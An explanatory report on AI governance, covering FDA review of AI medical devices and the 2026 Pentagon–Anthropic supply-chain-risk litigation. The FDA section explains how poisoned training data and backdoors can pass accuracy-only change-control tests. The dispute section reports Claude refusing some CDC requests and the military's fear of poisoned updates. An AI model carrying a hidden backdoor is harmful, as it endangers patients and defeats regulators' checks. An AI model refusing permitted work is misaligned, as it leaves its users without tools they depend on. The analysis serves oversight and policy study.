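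To address data poisoning, the vendor of the head-scan tool might show the FDA how it controls and checks its training scans. Reviewers could then see whether a single technician was able to plant a backdoor unnoticed, though they could not confirm that the model had none.

The draft also covers testing the clinician and device together as a "human-device team", the FDA's term for the pair. Faegre Drinker notes that the draft advises companies on when the team's performance should affect study design. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes further advice on the user interface and the risks of using the device wrongly.

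A usability test can show that a radiologist finds the score on the screen and understands it, but measuring whether she catches the tool's mistakes requires an experiment like those with mammograms.

### From first submission to a new base model

AI developers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, and a full FDA review of every new version would be slow. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA agree to certain changes in advance. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The 2022 law that created section 524B also gave these plans a legal basis. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA issued final guidance in August 2025, with a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

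Suppose the vendor of the head-scan tool submits a PCCP with its 510(k). The plan lets the vendor retrain the tool every six months on scans from approved hospitals, as long as the new version misses no more bleeds than the old one. The table shows how different changes to the tool might then proceed.

| Change | New submission | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a flaw in a software package | Usually no | The law requires the patch, and the vendor updates the SBOM |
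| New system for delivering updates | Possibly | If needed, a submission with full security documents |
| Retraining within the PCCP | No | The tests that the FDA agreed to in advance |
| Retraining outside the PCCP | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New performance data, possibly with only a short security file |
| Base model with a different structure | Probably, unless the PCCP covers it | New performance data and a fresh look at security |

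The FDA requires less security documentation for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, which is a weakness. These include changes to an algorithm that leave the software's structure and connections as they were. For such a change, the vendor supplies the SBOM, updates its earlier plan and reports any critical vulnerabilities. A new version of the base model with the same structure could qualify, and so could retraining on poisoned scans, since it changes only the weights and not the code.

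The FDA says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change. An undiscovered backdoor is not a known concern, so reviewers would also have to ask about the data. If the tests in a PCCP measure only accuracy on ordinary scans, a version with a backdoor can pass them, and the vendor can release it without another FDA review. A better PCCP would check new data and compare the old and new versions on real patients' scans before doctors see the new scores.

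The vendor at least controls when the head-scan tool's base model changes, because it keeps its own copy. If the vendor added a language model that drafted reports through a cloud service, the service's owner might change that model without telling the vendor. The FDA sought ideas on regulating such products in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy.

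Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' base models, ranging from keeping internal records to getting the FDA's authorisation before making a change. Authorisation would give the strongest control, but it works only if the device maker can keep using the old model while it waits. A contract with the vendor would need to guarantee this.

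The FDA also suggests that a base model's developer could send it a confidential "master file", which device makers could refer to in their submissions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the file would cover the origin of the training data and commitments about updates. This could help when, as MedTech Dive describes, neither the device maker nor the FDA knows how a purchased model works. But filing would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medicine might not bother. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe, perhaps without being able to read the file.

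### Effects and objections

The FDA seems to be asking harder questions about security. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices since the January 2025 draft and a related industry report, including questions about data poisoning and control over training data. Some companies were surprised to get detailed questions about products with nothing more than a USB port. These are the impressions of lawyers who advise device makers, and more questions do not prove that the devices became safer. But the increase suggests that the draft, though marked "Not for Implementation", already influences what companies have to explain.

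Hospitals see much less information than the FDA does. The draft recommends a public summary of each submission and includes an example "model card", a short description of a model and its performance. While it remains a draft, a hospital may have to ask the vendor where the training scans came from, or how many errors radiologists caught in testing, and make the answer a condition of purchase.

Companies object to the paperwork. Lenz (2025), in *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, warned them to expect to spend more time on design documents. The FDA responds that documentation should increase with risk. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs little, but one in a safety-critical control loop needs much more. This is sensible, though a small company may need expert help just to show that its risk is low.

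*FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Werner, 2025) reports that commenters on the draft wanted clearer rules on when changing an algorithm requires a new submission. The PCCP guidance later that year partly addressed this, but a company can plan only for changes it foresees, and it may not foresee a supplier withdrawing a base model at short notice.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also calls for clinician oversight to be central to the rules.

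Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA left open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only some healthcare applications as medical devices, so even its existing powers cover only part of a hospital's AI. The Chamber wants the FDA to respect that boundary, which exempts the makers of scheduling and billing software from rules written for scanners. An attacker can still enter through the billing software and move towards the scanners, so the FDA recommends that device makers assume an attacker already controls the hospital's network.

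## Military AI: the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department used supply-chain law without claiming to have found any tampering. Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws, and the dispute continues.

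### From partnership to exclusion

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the largely undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's contractors supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security users. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out the two disputed uses.

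In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered similar wording in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

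| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth tells military contractors to end all business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the measures in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures before her court |
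| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the department by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force for now.

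### Two laws and two definitions

The department relied on two statutes that define supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
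| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy or their contractors use |
| Court | Lin's court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Congress wrote the older law because it feared that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions describe the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". This matches the usual technical meaning of a supply-chain compromise, in which someone tampers with a component. In a March ruling excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin wrote that the department had never before applied this label to a US company.

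Both laws require the department to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. It can then refuse contracts with the supplier and stop other contractors from using the supplier's products in work for the department. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

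Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went much further by prohibiting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under it, a company that made aircraft parts for the military could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

A supplier can lose unrelated business even under a narrower exclusion, because a contractor may find it easier to drop a product than to prove that nobody used it on military work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

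### The department's case

The department mainly objects to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military can carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company's terms would give it an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

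Besides restricting Claude's use by contract, Anthropic trains it to refuse certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. A refusal during an operation would be an availability failure, and a commander could not easily predict when it would happen.

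The strongest version of this argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that an essential AI supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

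Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later moved away from that claim and argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version.

### The company's case

Anthropic argues against autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the proposed limits were based on knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess military expertise.

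Anthropic believed that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could resolve the concern about weapons' reliability, but would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, so its position was both moral and technical.

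Anthropic denied that it had a veto in practice. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. To change the model, Anthropic would have to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. The government did not rebut this evidence.

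Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with Claude could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### How the judges treated the arguments

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left its distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memo linked partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

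She also found that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the product that he then excluded as dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

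Lin rejected the argument that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court considered the newer law and saw the facts differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk the law covers. The majority relied on the restrictions built into Claude, the earlier refusals, and the dispute over the military operation, which left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

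The different statutes explain only part of this disagreement. One statute's "any person" is broader than the other's "an adversary", so a court could reject one designation and uphold the other. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, which does not depend on the wording of either law.

Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words describe narrower threats. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*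 (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

The government's fear of a poisoned update is more technically plausible than its record suggested. Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability. Experiments like those by Souly and colleagues could have supported its case, because their poisoned models performed normally on standard tests. But poisoning is just as hard to detect in other suppliers' models, including any that replace Claude. This is a stronger reason to improve testing and add a second supplier than to exclude one company.

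### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

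The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons. A ship's defences against a salvo of missiles may have to fire faster than anyone could approve each shot, so people exercise their judgment when they decide when and where to switch the defences on. The same arrangement would leave far more to the machine if the weapon were searching a city for people.

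The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. If machine learning changes how a system behaves, the system must go through testing again. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although certain defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

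The department could therefore argue that Anthropic's ban was unnecessary, because a weapon in which Claude performed unreliably should fail these tests. Anthropic could reply that the directive is the department's own policy, which it can revise or waive, whereas changing a contract needs both sides' consent. Governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but those rules cannot yet settle the question.

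Congress has required more reporting but has not set a stricter limit. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the department to tell Congress when it changes the directive, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Security rules for buying military AI

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, deals more directly with tampering. It requires the department to write a security policy for its AI systems and a framework of security requirements for the companies that supply them. The framework must address poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and risks from suppliers' own staff, and the department must write it into its purchasing rules. The act also requires the department to exclude AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems.

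A supplier could meet all of these security requirements and still refuse to let its model be used in autonomous weapons. Checks of the model's hash, signature and attestation can neither detect nor solve the problem this creates for a buyer that depends on the supplier. The buyer needs clear terms, a tested replacement and enough notice to switch.

Refusals built into a model fall between tampering and a contract dispute, because the supplier adds them openly but neither side can list every request that will trigger one. Before relying on a model, the military could test it with realistic requests, count the refusals, and agree with the supplier on a contractual deadline for fixing unwanted ones. These steps would address the department's concern about availability without anyone having to decide whether the supplier is hostile.

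The distinction also affects how fast a contractor should act. If a component may contain malware, the contractor should disconnect it at once and change any exposed passwords, as LiteLLM told its users. If the buyer has rejected the supplier's terms, an orderly replacement is usually enough. The department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, and Anthropic argued in court that using it for months contradicted the claim that it was dangerous. The delay fits a dispute over terms better than a fear of sabotage, though a military that depends on a model may be unable to remove it faster.
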